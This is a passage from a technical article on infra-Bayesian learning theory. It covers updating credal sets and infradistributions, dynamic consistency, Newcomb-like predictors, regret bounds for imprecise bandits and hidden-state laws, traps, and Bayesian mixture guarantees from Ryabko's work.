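| Law 2 | 0 to 1/4 | 0 | 0.75 |
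| Mixture with equal weights | 3/8 to 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| Union | 0 to 3/4 | 0 | 0.25 |

Each ticket's value is the average of its values under the two laws in the mixture, and the smaller of the two in the union. Aryal and colleagues point out that one can nest these operations freely. For example, an agent can hold a union of two families of environments, with an ordinary prior within each family.

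### Why updating each distribution separately fails

The obvious way to update a credal set, applying Bayes' rule to each member separately, loses information about how well each member predicted the observation. Kosoy and Appel consider a set of two distributions, one of which gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.01. After the update, both remain in the set on equal terms, even though the first gave the observation 50 times the probability. A Bayesian mixture would keep this information by shifting weight toward the first distribution, but a Knightian set doesn't assign weights to its members.

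The agent can preserve the difference by skipping the last step of Bayes' rule, which scales each distribution back up to a total of 1. The two distributions then keep totals of 0.5 and 0.01. But suppose an action now has utility $x$ if the first distribution is right and $y$ if the second is, both between 0 and 1. Multiplied by the totals, these become $0.5x$ and $0.01y$. The minimum will nearly always be $0.01y$, so the agent would plan for the distribution that did worse at predicting what it saw.

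The missing quantity is the reward the agent would have received if it had observed something else. If that reward is 1 under both distributions, the full values are $0.5+0.5x$ and $0.99+0.01y$, and the first is nearly always smaller. If it is 0 under both, $0.01y$ was the worst case from the start, and the agent was right to plan for it. The correct choice after an observation therefore depends on the rewards in the branches that did not happen.

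Kosoy and Appel work this out in an example with a fair coin. The agent sees the coin land, says "heads" or "tails", and gets a reward. It has Knightian uncertainty between two environments:

- In COPY, it gets 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says. After heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

Before the toss there are four policies to choose from.

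| Says after heads | Says after tails | Value in COPY | Value in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to say "tails" whatever happens. Suppose the coin lands heads. This had probability 1/2 in both environments, so updating each one separately leaves the agent exactly as unsure as before about which one it is in. Saying "heads" yields 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" yields 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent is now indifferent between the two, although it clearly preferred "tails" when it made its plan.

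To repair this, the agent carries over the value of the tails branch. It would have said "tails" there, which contributes 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. With these amounts added, the options after heads are:

- Saying "heads" is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.25.
- Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.5.

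These are the worst cases of the first two plans in the table, and the agent again prefers "tails".

This property is called dynamic consistency. If two policies differ only in what they do after some history, and one looks better once the agent has updated on that history, it must also have looked better at the outset. Indifference is a mild violation, but a small change to the example produces a reversal. Suppose that in REVERSE HEADS, saying "heads" after heads gives 0.1 instead of 0. With separate updates, the worst case after heads is now 0.1 for "heads" and still 0 for "tails", so the agent abandons its plan and says "heads". This lowers its worst case, judged from the start, from 0.5 to 0.3.

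The amounts carried over depend on what the agent would have done in the other branch. Suppose it had mistakenly been set to say "heads" after tails. That branch would contribute 0 in COPY and still 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. After heads, saying "heads" would then have a worst case of 0.25 and saying "tails" a worst case of 0, so the best answer changes to "heads". An infra-Bayesian agent therefore needs to know both what it has seen and what it would have done in the other branch before it can choose.

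An infra-Bayesian agent that can see the coin still counts the value of the branch that didn't happen. For an agent with a single probability distribution, this makes no practical difference, because the other branch adds the same constant to every option. For an infra-Bayesian agent, each distribution in the set adds a different constant, so leaving them out can change which distribution is the worst. The main argument for including them is that guarantees about learning apply to a policy as judged from the start, and no longer cover an agent that abandons its policy midway. The argument is weaker if the agent has meanwhile become a better reasoner, since it may then have good reason to trust its present judgement over its earlier plan.

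### The update rule

The formal version keeps track of both extra quantities, the scale and the value carried over. An affine measure, or a-measure, is a pair $(\lambda\mu, b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution over histories, $\lambda\ge 0$ is its scale and $b\ge 0$ is an added constant. It gives a reward function $f$ the value

$$\lambda E_\mu[f]+b.$$

An infradistribution is a closed convex set of a-measures, and its lower expectation $\underline{E}[f]$ is the smallest value that any of them gives. An ordinary credal set is the special case in which every member has $\lambda=1$ and $b=0$. (The full definition also admits measures with negative parts, provided $b$ is large enough to make up for them. They simplify the proofs and play no part in the examples here.)

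Let $L$ be 1 on the histories that agree with the observation and 0 on all others, and let $g$ be the reward in the histories that the observation rules out. The raw update, in the notation of Aryal and colleagues, is

$$(\lambda\mu,\ b)\ \mapsto\ \big(\lambda\mu L,\ \ b+\lambda\mu((1-L)g)\big).$$

The first part keeps only the histories that are still possible, without rescaling their probabilities. The second adds the expected reward from the excluded histories to the constant. After heads, COPY has a scale of 0.5 and a constant of 0.5, and REVERSE HEADS has a scale of 0.5 and a constant of 0.25.

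Renormalisation then shifts and rescales the whole set so that a reward of 0 everywhere has a lower expectation of 0 and a reward of 1 everywhere has a lower expectation of 1. With $\underline{E}$ now standing for the lower expectation after the raw update, each a-measure $(m,b)$ becomes

$$\frac{\big(m,\ b-\underline{E}[0]\big)}{\underline{E}[1]-\underline{E}[0]}.$$

In the example, $\underline{E}[0]=\min(0.5, 0.25)=0.25$ and $\underline{E}[1]=\min(1, 0.75)=0.75$. Subtracting 0.25 and dividing by the difference, 0.5, gives both environments a scale of 1, with a constant of 0.5 for COPY and 0 for REVERSE HEADS. "Heads" now has a value of 0 and "tails" a value of 0.5. Renormalisation doesn't change the order of the options, because it applies the same shift and scaling to every member. It fails only if $\underline{E}[1]=\underline{E}[0]$, meaning Murphy can make all further rewards irrelevant.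 This corresponds to conditioning on an event of probability zero in ordinary probability theory.

COPY still has a constant of 0.5 after renormalisation, so the updated belief is no longer a plain credal set. The discussion under *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, a later post in Kosoy and Appel's sequence, confirms that this is the general rule for credal sets. The theory needs infradistributions because an agent can start with a set of probability distributions, but after its first observation it usually needs the scales and constants as well.

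If the set has a single member $(\mu,0)$, the raw update gives $(\mu L,\ \mu((1-L)g))$. Renormalisation subtracts the constant and divides by $\mu(L)$, the probability of the observation, which leaves

$$\left(\frac{\mu L}{\mu(L)},\ 0\right).$$

This is Bayes' rule, and $g$ has dropped out. Aryal and colleagues checked their program against this result in four two-armed bandit environments. An infra-Bayesian agent with a single a-measure and a standard Bayesian agent with the same hypotheses behaved identically at every step.

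The prior over laws also updates in a way that resembles Bayes' rule. The new weights are

$$w_i'=\frac{w_i\,p_i}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j},\qquad p_i=\underline{E}_i[L+(1-L)g]-\underline{E}_i[(1-L)g],$$

where $\underline{E}_i$ is the lower expectation under law $i$ before the observation. For a single distribution, $p_i$ is just the probability of the observation. For a larger set, it depends on $g$. Take again the set whose members give the observation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01. If the agent would have received nothing in the excluded histories, $p_i$ is 0.01, the lower probability of the observation. If it would have received the maximum reward of 1 there, $p_i$ is 0.5, the upper probability. So the updated weights are not purely a measure of how well each law predicted the data. They also reflect how much the agent still stands to gain or lose if that law holds.

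Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent of this rule in 1993, expressed in terms of preferences between actions. Kosoy and Appel mainly added the connection to reinforcement learning, where an agent makes a long series of decisions and has to learn from them.

The rule is also practical to compute in small cases. The worst case always occurs at a corner of the set, and the raw update is linear, so it never creates new corners. An agent can therefore store a short list of a-measures and update each one. The program by Aryal and colleagues works this way, but so far only for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. Doing the same for large environments remains an open problem.

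### Predictors and Newcomb's problem

An environment can be hard to model because it contains a model of the agent, as in the Omega example. AXRP presents this as the second problem that infra-Bayesianism addresses, the first being that the truth may lie outside the hypothesis class. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. In the version by Aryal and colleagues, a transparent box holds $1, and an opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. The agent may take the opaque box or both. The argument for taking both is that the contents are already fixed, so taking both yields $1 more. But if the predictor expects an agent to reason this way, the opaque box is empty.

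The predictor responds to the agent's policy, whereas an ordinary environment responds to its actions. Kosoy and Appel encode this with one environment for each policy the predictor might have expected, here one with a full box and one with an empty box. With only these two environments, Murphy would always choose the empty box, and the agent would take both boxes to get the sure dollar. They therefore add the Nirvana trick, a rule that gives the agent an enormous or even infinite reward if it ever acts against the prediction built into its environment. To avoid giving that reward, Murphy always chooses an environment in which the prediction is correct. An agent that takes one box then gets 10 dollars and an agent that takes both gets 1, so the infra-Bayesian agent takes one box.

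The trick works only if the agent can contradict a wrong prediction. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and a perfect predictor fills the second box only if it expects the agent to leave the 1 dollar behind when that box is full. If the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes, it leaves the second one empty, so the agent never gets a chance to contradict the prediction. A law can still represent this problem if it maps each policy directly to its results, but such laws are less like the environments that learning algorithms can handle.

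Aryal and colleagues used a direct mapping of this kind for an imperfect predictor. If the agent takes one box with probability $p$ and the predictor expects this with probability $q$, the expected reward is $10q+(1-p)$ dollars. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking one box yields 9 dollars on average and taking both yields 2. The two choices yield the same average reward at an accuracy of 55%, and in simulations the agent chose correctly both above and below that accuracy. However, its programmers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, which left nothing for the agent to learn or for Murphy to choose. The agent succeeded because it compared whole policies instead of single actions, and an agent with a single probability distribution for each policy could do the same.

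## What infra-Bayesian agents are proved to achieve

In Aryal and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the agent knew its law from the start. Usually an agent has to learn from experience which laws hold. The theorems about this kind of learning resemble those for Bayesian learners, in that the class must still contain a true law, but that law can describe only part of the environment.

### Forecasts that converge to a partial truth

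The earliest result predates infra-Bayesianism and concerns prediction only. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, considers an endless sequence of observations and a countable set of incomplete models, each of which is a convex set of probability distributions over whole sequences. These are laws for an observer that does not act. She proved that a single forecaster can serve for all of them. If the true distribution belongs to a model $M$ in the set, then with probability one

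$$d_n\big(F_n(x_{<n}),\ M_n(x_{<n})\big)\to 0,$$

where $F_n(x_{<n})$ is the forecast after $n$ observations, $M_n(x_{<n})$ is the set of forecasts that the members of $M$ would give after the same observations, and $d_n$ is the distance to the nearest of them.

Suppose bits arrive in pairs and the second bit always repeats the first, while the first bits follow no rule that a computer could work out. The forecaster's probability that the next pair will match goes to one, and so does its probability that the pair a hundred pairs ahead will match. It has no guarantee about its forecasts of the first bits. If several models are true at once, the forecasts converge to every one of them, even if the environment reacts to the forecasts.

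The convergence is weaker than in the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, which covers events in the infinite future. Kosoy uses the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, in which two futures are close if they first differ far ahead. In her example, a difference in the next bit has size 1, and one that first appears ten bits later has size about 1/1000. A forecaster could therefore satisfy Kosoy's theorem if, after seeing $n$ pairs, it gave each later pair an independent $1/n$ chance of a mismatch. As $n$ grows, it becomes nearly certain that the next hundred pairs will match, but it always gives probability zero to all the remaining pairs matching. One can choose a metric that gives more weight to distant differences, but the forecaster depends on that choice.

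The proof treats the forecast as the prices in a betting market. Each model has gamblers who make money whenever the model is true and the forecast strays from it. If the forecast gives the next pair only an 80% chance of matching, a gambler pays 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does, and gains 20 cents. The market sets its prices so that the gamblers as a group never make a net profit, which puts a limit on what any one of them can win. With a limit of 5 dollars, the forecast could drop to 80% or lower at most 25 times. Such prices exist by a fixed-point theorem, but the result gives no rate of convergence and ignores the cost of computing the forecasts. (A Bayesian mixture of all computable hypotheses can also learn some rules of this kind.)

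*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) counts mistakes in a simpler setting without probabilities. Each hypothesis maps a situation to a set of permitted outcomes. For example, the laws of physics limit where a car can be a second from now, but leave open what the driver does. The learner also predicts a set. It makes a mistake if the actual outcome falls outside its prediction, or if its prediction includes an outcome the true hypothesis forbids. For any class of hypotheses, the lowest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee over $N$ rounds either is bounded by a constant, grows like $\sqrt N$ up to logarithmic factors, or grows in proportion to $N$.

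Partial hypotheses can be much slower to learn than complete ones. With 1,024 complete hypotheses, a learner can predict what most of the remaining hypotheses predict, so each mistake rules out at least half of them and it makes at most 10 mistakes. Suppose instead that there are 1,024 situations and 1,024 partial hypotheses, each of which requires a 1 in a different situation and allows both 0 and 1 in all the others. A learner that predicts "0 or 1" in the situation where the true hypothesis requires a 1 makes a mistake without finding out, because the 1 it sees fits its prediction. If it predicts 1 in each situation until it sees a 0 there, it can make up to 1,023 mistakes, and no learner can guarantee fewer over a long enough series.

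### Regret against a law

An agent's actions also affect its rewards, so good forecasts are not enough. The regret of a policy $\pi$ under a law $\Lambda$ is the shortfall of its worst case against the best worst case that any policy achieves:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\Lambda)=\max_{\pi'}V_\Lambda(\pi')-V_\Lambda(\pi).$$

If every credal set in the law has a single member, this is ordinary regret.

A class of laws is learnable if a single family of policies, with one policy for each length of life, has regret that goes to zero under every law in the class as life gets longer. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* measures length of life by a discount factor $\gamma$, which weights a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. A $\gamma$ of 0.99 corresponds to a life of about 100 steps, and learnability concerns the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The value $V$ is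 scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step gives $V = 1$ for every $\gamma$.

Infra-Bayesian regret bounds compare the agent with what a law guarantees, whereas most work on adversarial environments compares it with the best fixed choice in hindsight. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) supports using the lower standard by citing environments with multi-step episodes where regret against the best choice in hindsight has a lower bound that grows exponentially with episode length.

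The simplest learnable classes consist of infra-bandits. An infra-bandit assigns each action a fixed credal set, and each time the agent takes an action, Murphy picks a distribution from that action's set. For example, one action might give a reward with probability between 0.3 and 0.7, while another makes two outcomes equally likely but doesn't otherwise constrain the distribution. The agent knows the class but not which infra-bandit it faces.

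A simple policy learns any such class. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest average reward so far and keeps trying the others, but less and less often. Let $v$ be the best worst-case reward per step under the true law, and $a$ an action that guarantees it. Murphy cannot push the expected reward of $a$ below $v$, so by the law of large numbers the average reward of $a$ ends up at $v$ or higher. If the action the agent mostly takes has a lower average than $a$, the agent switches. In the long run, the agent's overall average reward is therefore at least $v$, whatever Murphy does.

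Murphy can still mislead the agent along the way. In Aryal and colleagues' experiment, one arm has a reward probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other between 0.4 and 0.8, but suppose that the agent doesn't know these limits. Murphy keeps the second arm at 0.4. It sets the first arm to 0.7 for 1,000 steps so that the agent comes to prefer it, and then drops it to 0.3. The agent keeps choosing the first arm until that arm's average reward has fallen to 0.4, which takes another 3,000 steps. The agent's own average is then 0.4, exactly what the law guarantees. Switching right after the drop would have given it an average of 0.475, but infra-Bayesian regret doesn't count this difference.

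A more general theorem, which Matolcsi credits to Kosoy and states without proof, covers laws with finitely many hidden states. The current state and the agent's action determine a credal set, and Murphy picks the distribution of the next state from it. A class of such laws is learnable if every law in it is communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other with probability one, whichever of the allowed distributions Murphy picks.

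The agent described in the previous section, which maximises the average of its laws' values under a prior, also learns every countable learnable class if each law has a positive weight. However, its policy is usually intractable to compute, so most of the theory concerns bounds that simpler algorithms can meet.

### Why traps defeat both theories

Requiring laws to be communicating excludes traps. In HeavenHell, the first move determines whether the agent incurs no loss or the maximum loss forever. An ordinary environment is a law with single-member credal sets, so HeavenHell and its mirror image also form a class of two laws. An agent that goes left with probability $p$ has regret $1-p$ in one and $p$ in the other. One of these is at least 1/2, however long the agent lives, so the class is not learnable in either theory.

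Merging the two into one law doesn't help, because Murphy would then choose whichever environment punishes the agent's first move, and every policy that doesn't randomise would have a value of zero. If the agent can't randomise, its regret is therefore also zero, and it meets the standard even though it ends up in hell.

Each of the positive results assumes there are no traps. An infra-bandit puts the same limits on Murphy at every step, a communicating law always lets the agent return to where it was, and Appel and Kosoy's agents learn over episodes that each start afresh. Matolcsi considers traps a serious problem because the real world is full of them, most notably death, but regards them as a separate open problem that infra-Bayesianism does not try to solve.

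### How fast agents can learn

Learnability doesn't rule out learning that takes astronomically long. Speed is usually measured by how total regret grows with the number of rounds $T$. If total regret grows like $\sqrt T$, the average regret per round shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, so an agent needs four times as many rounds to halve the average.

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved a bound of this kind for infra-bandits in which each law imposes linear equations on the probabilities of the outcomes. Her algorithm, IUCB, builds on a standard one called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". UCB adds to each arm's average reward a margin that shrinks as the agent tries the arm more often, then picks the arm with the highest total. The agent does well if this high estimate is right and learns something if it is wrong, which can't happen very often. An agent using IUCB is similarly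 optimistic about which law holds, but pessimistic about what Murphy will do under it.

As Appel and Kosoy restate it, the bound is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$Z^2\left(\frac1S+1\right)R\sqrt{WT}.$$

Here $Z$ is the dimension of the space of laws, and $W$ is the dimension of the space in which the equations take their values. $R$ is a kind of condition number, which measures how much small errors can distort a solution. $S$ is the sine of an angle, and is small when the distributions that a law permits lie almost flat against the edge of the set of all distributions.

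A disc of radius 1 with a line across it shows why the angle matters. The disc is the set of possible outcomes, the line is the law, and the permitted outcomes are where the two overlap. Moving the line by 0.01 barely changes the overlap if the line goes through the centre, but if it only touches the edge, moving it inwards by 0.01 turns a single permitted point into a segment of length 0.28. So the agent has to know such a law very precisely before it can work out the worst case. Kosoy also proved lower bounds, in special cases, on how the regret must grow with the dimension, $S$ and $R$.

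The bound does not depend on the number of arms or outcomes, but its dependence on dimension is not the best possible. Kosoy's setting includes, as a special case, the ordinary linear bandit, in which the expected reward is a linear function of $D$ features of the arm. Her bound for this case is of order $D^2\sqrt T$. Dani, Hayes and Kakade gave an algorithm that achieves $D\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, and proved that no algorithm can do better. With ten features, Kosoy's bound is therefore about ten times larger. Appel and Kosoy removed this gap by replacing $Z^2$ with $Z$.

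They did so within a general theory of which classes of laws are learnable. Its main quantity, the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, measures roughly how much regret an agent risks under laws that it cannot yet distinguish from its current beliefs by observation. Let $\varepsilon$ be the size of the differences it cannot yet detect. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of $\varepsilon$, and the agent can estimate well enough, its regret grows no faster than $T^{1-\delta}$ for some $\delta > 0$. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm can achieve such a bound.

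Estimation is harder for laws than for ordinary hypotheses. Suppose a true law gives an arm an expected reward of at least 0.7, the actual expected reward is 0.8, and the agent estimates 0.9. The estimate is consistent with the law, so checking it against the law reveals no error, and the agent can overrate the arm forever. Appel and Kosoy's estimator is again a betting market, with one bettor for each law and an extra, pessimistic bettor who profits when the estimates are too high. With 1,000 laws and a 1% chance of failure, the total error against a true law, in squared Hellinger distance, is at most $\ln(2\times1000/0.01)\approx12.2$, however long the agent runs. This is close to the bound for Bayesian updating.

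They also treat environments with several steps per episode, where Murphy influences each move between states. With $H$ steps per episode, $K$ states and $A$ actions, the bound on regret over $T$ episodes is of order $\sqrt{H^2K^3AT}$. The best earlier bound grew like $T^{2/3}$, so the new one is lower once $T$ is large enough. With ten states and two actions, that would take about 20 million episodes, ignoring constants, logarithms and a difference in how the two results scale rewards.

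None of these results comes with an efficient algorithm. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the first result that does, but it is more limited. Its learner runs in polynomial time and has regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, for linear laws where the arms and the outcomes each fill a Euclidean ball, such as a disc or a solid sphere. The growth in $T$ is the best possible, because ordinary linear bandits already require it.

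A simpler version of their algorithm plays one arm for a block of $n$ rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average fits what the agent has learned about the law so far, the agent leaves its estimate alone, and the block's regret is at most about $\sqrt n$. If the average is a surprise, the regret can be as large as $n$, but the agent widens its estimate to include it, and this happens only about $\log n$ times. Up to logarithmic factors, the total is

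$$n+\frac{T}{\sqrt n},$$

which is smallest at about $n=T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, this means blocks of 10,000 and a total regret in the tens of thousands. The better version ends a block as soon as the evidence of a surprise is strong enough, which brings the total down to the order of $\sqrt T$, or 1,000. By the authors' account, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement, working from their notes.

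Small generalisations make the problem NP-hard, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it unless one exists for every problem in the class NP. This happens if the outcomes fill a simplex instead of a ball, or if the arms fill a general polytope, a shape with flat faces. A simplex is the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes, so the first case is an ordinary one. In both cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the agent knows the true law. If the list of arms is short, an agent can learn efficiently with Exp3, an older algorithm for adversarial bandits.

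### The square-free sequence

These bounds limit regret under a law, but they do not directly show that an agent behaves sensibly in a particular environment. Matolcsi's square-free sequence is a good test of this. It has a 0 in every position divisible by a square greater than 1 and a 1 everywhere else, and a policy can learn the class of finite-state hypotheses and still fail on it.

When the agent's loss depends only on its own actions, as in that example, infra-Bayesianism solves the problem by adding the law "anything may happen" to the class. Under this law, Murphy can produce the square-free sequence, or any other sequence that triggers the bad action, and the policy then has the maximum regret. So a policy that learns this class must avoid the bad action almost entirely, whatever it observes.

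In Matolcsi's harder test, the agent loses 1 point for taking the bad action and also loses 5 points for each 1 it observes. The test considers only laws that constrain the observations in the same way whatever the agent does. Under the law "anything may happen", Murphy now prefers an endless run of 1s to a sequence that tricks the agent, so the policy goes unpunished.

The solution is a law that describes part of the sequence. Every fourth and every ninth bit is 0, and the others can be 0 or 1. An agent can represent this law with a counter that runs repeatedly from 1 to 36. Murphy can put 1s in at most 3/4 × 8/9 = 2/3 of the positions, and about 61% of all numbers are square-free.

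| Sequence | Laws that permit it | Loss per step, always taking the good action | Loss per step, with the bad habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1s | "anything may happen" only | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1s except in every fourth and ninth position | both | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Square-free sequence | both | 3.04 | 4.04 |

The bad habit makes no difference in the first two rows, because the agent drops it as soon as the observations depart from the square-free pattern. Under "anything may happen", the worst case is 5 for both policies, so neither has any regret. Under the partial law, the worst case is 3.33 for the good policy and 4.04 for the one with the bad habit, a regret of 0.71 at every step. A policy that learns a class containing this law can't have the bad habit, even though the law doesn't cover squares above 9.

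Murphy gains by the trick only if the partial law is close enough to the truth. If each 1 carried a 20-point penalty, Murphy would do slightly better with 1s in all the free positions (13.33 against 13.16). The agent would then need a finer law, for example one that also sets every 25th bit to 0. Matolcsi thinks the main hope of infra-Bayesian learning is that a class of laws small enough for an agent to hold could still contain a law close enough to each environment the agent is likely to meet.

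Some foolish policies still have low regret. Take Matolcsi's earlier agent, which keeps choosing the bad action as long as the observations alternate, and suppose that each law in its class only limits the probability of a 1 at every step. If the upper limit is 0.9, the pattern has at most a 0.5% chance of lasting 100 steps. If the upper limit is 1, Murphy produces only 1s, because the agent then loses 5 points per step instead of 3.5. The policy therefore has low regret under every law in the class, yet it takes the bad action forever if the real environment alternates. Including laws that treat the actions differently can rule out this particular policy. For example, under a law where the good action is always followed by a 0 and the bad action can be followed by either observation, Murphy would keep the pattern going.

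Matolcsi illustrates the general problem with an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket, and none of its laws can explain why Murphy would allow so much good luck. The regret bound applies only when Murphy does its worst, so from then on the agent could touch the stove without violating the bound.

One proposed remedy is to add laws that cap the average amount of unexplained bad luck, but it is unclear over what period to take the average. If the period is fixed, an environment with ever longer runs of good and bad luck will break every such law. If the period is the agent's whole life, the laws may no longer be learnable. For example, a law might be that the stove burns the agent for half its life and turns things to gold afterwards, which the agent could test only by being burned for half its life.

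In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Kosoy agreed that the regret bound does not rule out touching the stove, but she expects a natural algorithm, such as a UCB-style one, to touch it only if some plausible law makes that worthwhile. She also proposed a stronger requirement meant to exclude such behaviour, which was that the agent converge to a policy that is optimal for the true law and stays optimal when a little noise is added to the law. She then withdrew the proposal because several laws can be true at once and may not share an optimal policy.

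### Realizability one level up

Every guarantee in this section requires the hypothesis class to contain a true law. Kosoy and Pathak say that their class does contain the "ground truth hypothesis", but that each hypothesis specifies only part of the environment. A sceptic could reply that infra-Bayesianism has only moved the realizability assumption from environments to laws.

This is correct as a description. It is also easy to satisfy the assumption, because one can always add the law "anything may happen", which is true of every environment. What matters is how much a true law guarantees. As Appel and Kosoy point out, an agent with low regret under every law in its class gets an average reward that is close to the best guarantee of any true law, or higher:

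$$\text{average reward}\ \gtrsim\ \max_{\Lambda\ \text{true}}\ \max_{\pi}\,V_\Lambda(\pi).$$

Suppose an agent guesses bits and has three laws: anything may happen, every fourth bit is 0, and every even-numbered bit is 0. If the even-numbered bits are all 0, the agent is guaranteed to guess at least about half the bits correctly in the long run, even if a process far more complex than the agent produces the odd ones. If only the rule about every fourth bit holds, it is still guaranteed about a quarter. If neither rule holds, it is not guaranteed any correct guesses. A Bayesian convergence theorem that needs a grain of truth gives no such partial guarantee, because a complete description of the environment is false if even one feature is wrong.

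The argument from irreflexivity also no longer applies, because a law can be much simpler than a world that satisfies it. Kosoy and Pathak's example is a game between Alice and Bob, each of whom assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against the whole class may lie outside it. If Alice plays such a strategy, Bob's assumption is false, and Bob's strategy can make Alice's assumption false in the same way. A law that fixes the rules of the game and leaves the opponent's strategy open is true for both of them, but each can then count only on what the rules guarantee against the worst possible opponent.

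A law still has to be exactly true for its guarantee to hold, so a single exception to "every even bit is 0" ends the guarantee. The agent can allow for noise by using a looser law, which is more likely to be true but guarantees less. For example, if the law is only that each even bit is 0 with a probability of at least 0.99, whatever came before, the guaranteed share of correct guesses falls from 50% to 49.5%.

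The remaining assumption is that the world obeys some laws that are simple enough for an agent to learn and strict enough to be useful. This is far more plausible than assuming that an agent's hypotheses include a complete model of the world, but no theorem establishes it. Matolcsi doubts that we can learn much from theory about which class of laws would be both rich enough and realistic. Kosoy finds it natural to assume that a prior can be both rich and tractable. Her evidence is that deep learning, a simple kind of algorithm, works well across very different domains, and she thinks there is probably a mathematical reason for this.

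## The Bayesian answer that a rich enough mixture suffices

A Bayesian can accept that the true environment is never in the hypothesis class and still hold that a learner has some guarantees. The most useful guarantee for prediction does not require any hypothesis in the class to be true.

### A loss bound for false hypotheses

The inequality behind the first section's loss bounds, $\xi(x)\ge w(\mu)\,\mu(x)$, doesn't require $\mu$ to be the true environment. It holds for every hypothesis $\nu_k$ in the class, true or false, and every sequence $x$. With $w_k$ for the prior weight of $\nu_k$, taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

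$$-\log_2\xi(x)\ \le\ -\log_2\nu_k(x)+\log_2\frac{1}{w_k}.$$

A hypothesis with a prior weight of 1/1024 can therefore beat the mixture by at most 10 bits in total, however long the sequence is and whatever produced it. Over a million observations, that is 0.00001 bits per observation. Ryabko (2019), in *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors*, traces the use of such countable mixtures for prediction back to Zvonkin and Levin (1970) and Solomonoff (1978).

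The doubling runs of coin flips show how much a richer mixture can help. On the first 1,023 flips, the learner that considers only fixed biases has a log loss of about 944 bits. We can add the hypothesis that each flip repeats the previous one with probability 0.99. This hypothesis is false, because the runs follow an exact rule, but it loses only 0.0145 bits on each repeat and 6.6 bits on each of the nine switches, about 75 bits in all. A mixture that gives it a prior weight of 1/1024 therefore loses at most about 85 bits, even though none of the mixture's hypotheses describes the sequence correctly.

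The last step of Kosoy and Gelb's argument, that the guarantees of Bayesian learning assume a true hypothesis, is too strong for prediction. The Bayesian has a guarantee relative to the best hypothesis in the class, even if no hypothesis is true. If every hypothesis predicts badly, the mixture may too, which is why the Bayesian answer calls for a rich class.

### Putting the unpredictable part into the class

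The bound requires each hypothesis to have a positive weight, so it covers only countable classes. Many natural classes are larger, such as the set of all sequences in which every even-numbered bit is 0. Ryabko's first theorem deals with these. Let $C$ be any set of processes and $\rho$ any predictor at all. For a process $\mu$ in $C$, let $L_n(\mu,\rho)$ be the expected extra log loss, over $n$ observations from $\mu$, of forecasting with $\rho$ instead of the true probabilities. Then some mixture $\nu$ of countably many members of $C$ satisfies

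$$L_n(\mu,\nu)\ \le\ L_n(\mu,\rho)+8\log_2 n+O(\log\log n)$$

for every $\mu$ in $C$. Over a million observations, the main extra term is about 160 bits. The theorem places no conditions on $C$, so whatever clever method someone finds for predicting the processes in $C$, some prior over $C$ does almost as well on every one of them.

One of Ryabko's examples helps explain this. Let $C$ contain every infinite sequence of bits in which the share of 1s tends to 1/3. Each hypothesis predicts the bits of one sequence with certainty, so it is useless for almost every other sequence in the class. A forecaster that always gives 1 a probability of 1/3 loses about 0.92 bits per observation on every sequence in $C$, and no forecaster can guarantee less in the long run. A mixture of countably many of these hypotheses can do as well, because only about $2^{0.92n}$ sequences of length $n$ have a third of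 their bits equal to 1. A mixture that gives equal weight to one member of $C$ starting with each of these sequences loses about $0.92n$ bits on any of them. Repeating this for lengths 2, 4, 8 and so on, and mixing the results, gives a prior that works for every length.

The general proof also uses the fact that there are only finitely many sequences of each length. It shows that a good prior exists, but Ryabko says that finding one is a separate problem. He also shows that for some classes no constant can replace the $8\log_2 n$, although the extra loss might grow much more slowly than that.

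The theorem assumes that the true process is in $C$. Ryabko's second theorem, about data from outside the class, is much less favourable to mixtures. He therefore advises making the class large enough to include the true process, even if no predictor can then bring its average loss down to zero. The class can represent any completely unknown part of the process as an arbitrary sequence. For example, if someone could predict a market only after a fall in price, the class would combine a model of what follows a fall with every possible sequence of events at other times.

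This is much like a law. The law of even zeros is a set of processes, and Ryabko's advice amounts to using that set as the class. To model the unknown part, he suggests independent fair coin flips, the simplest distribution over all sequences.

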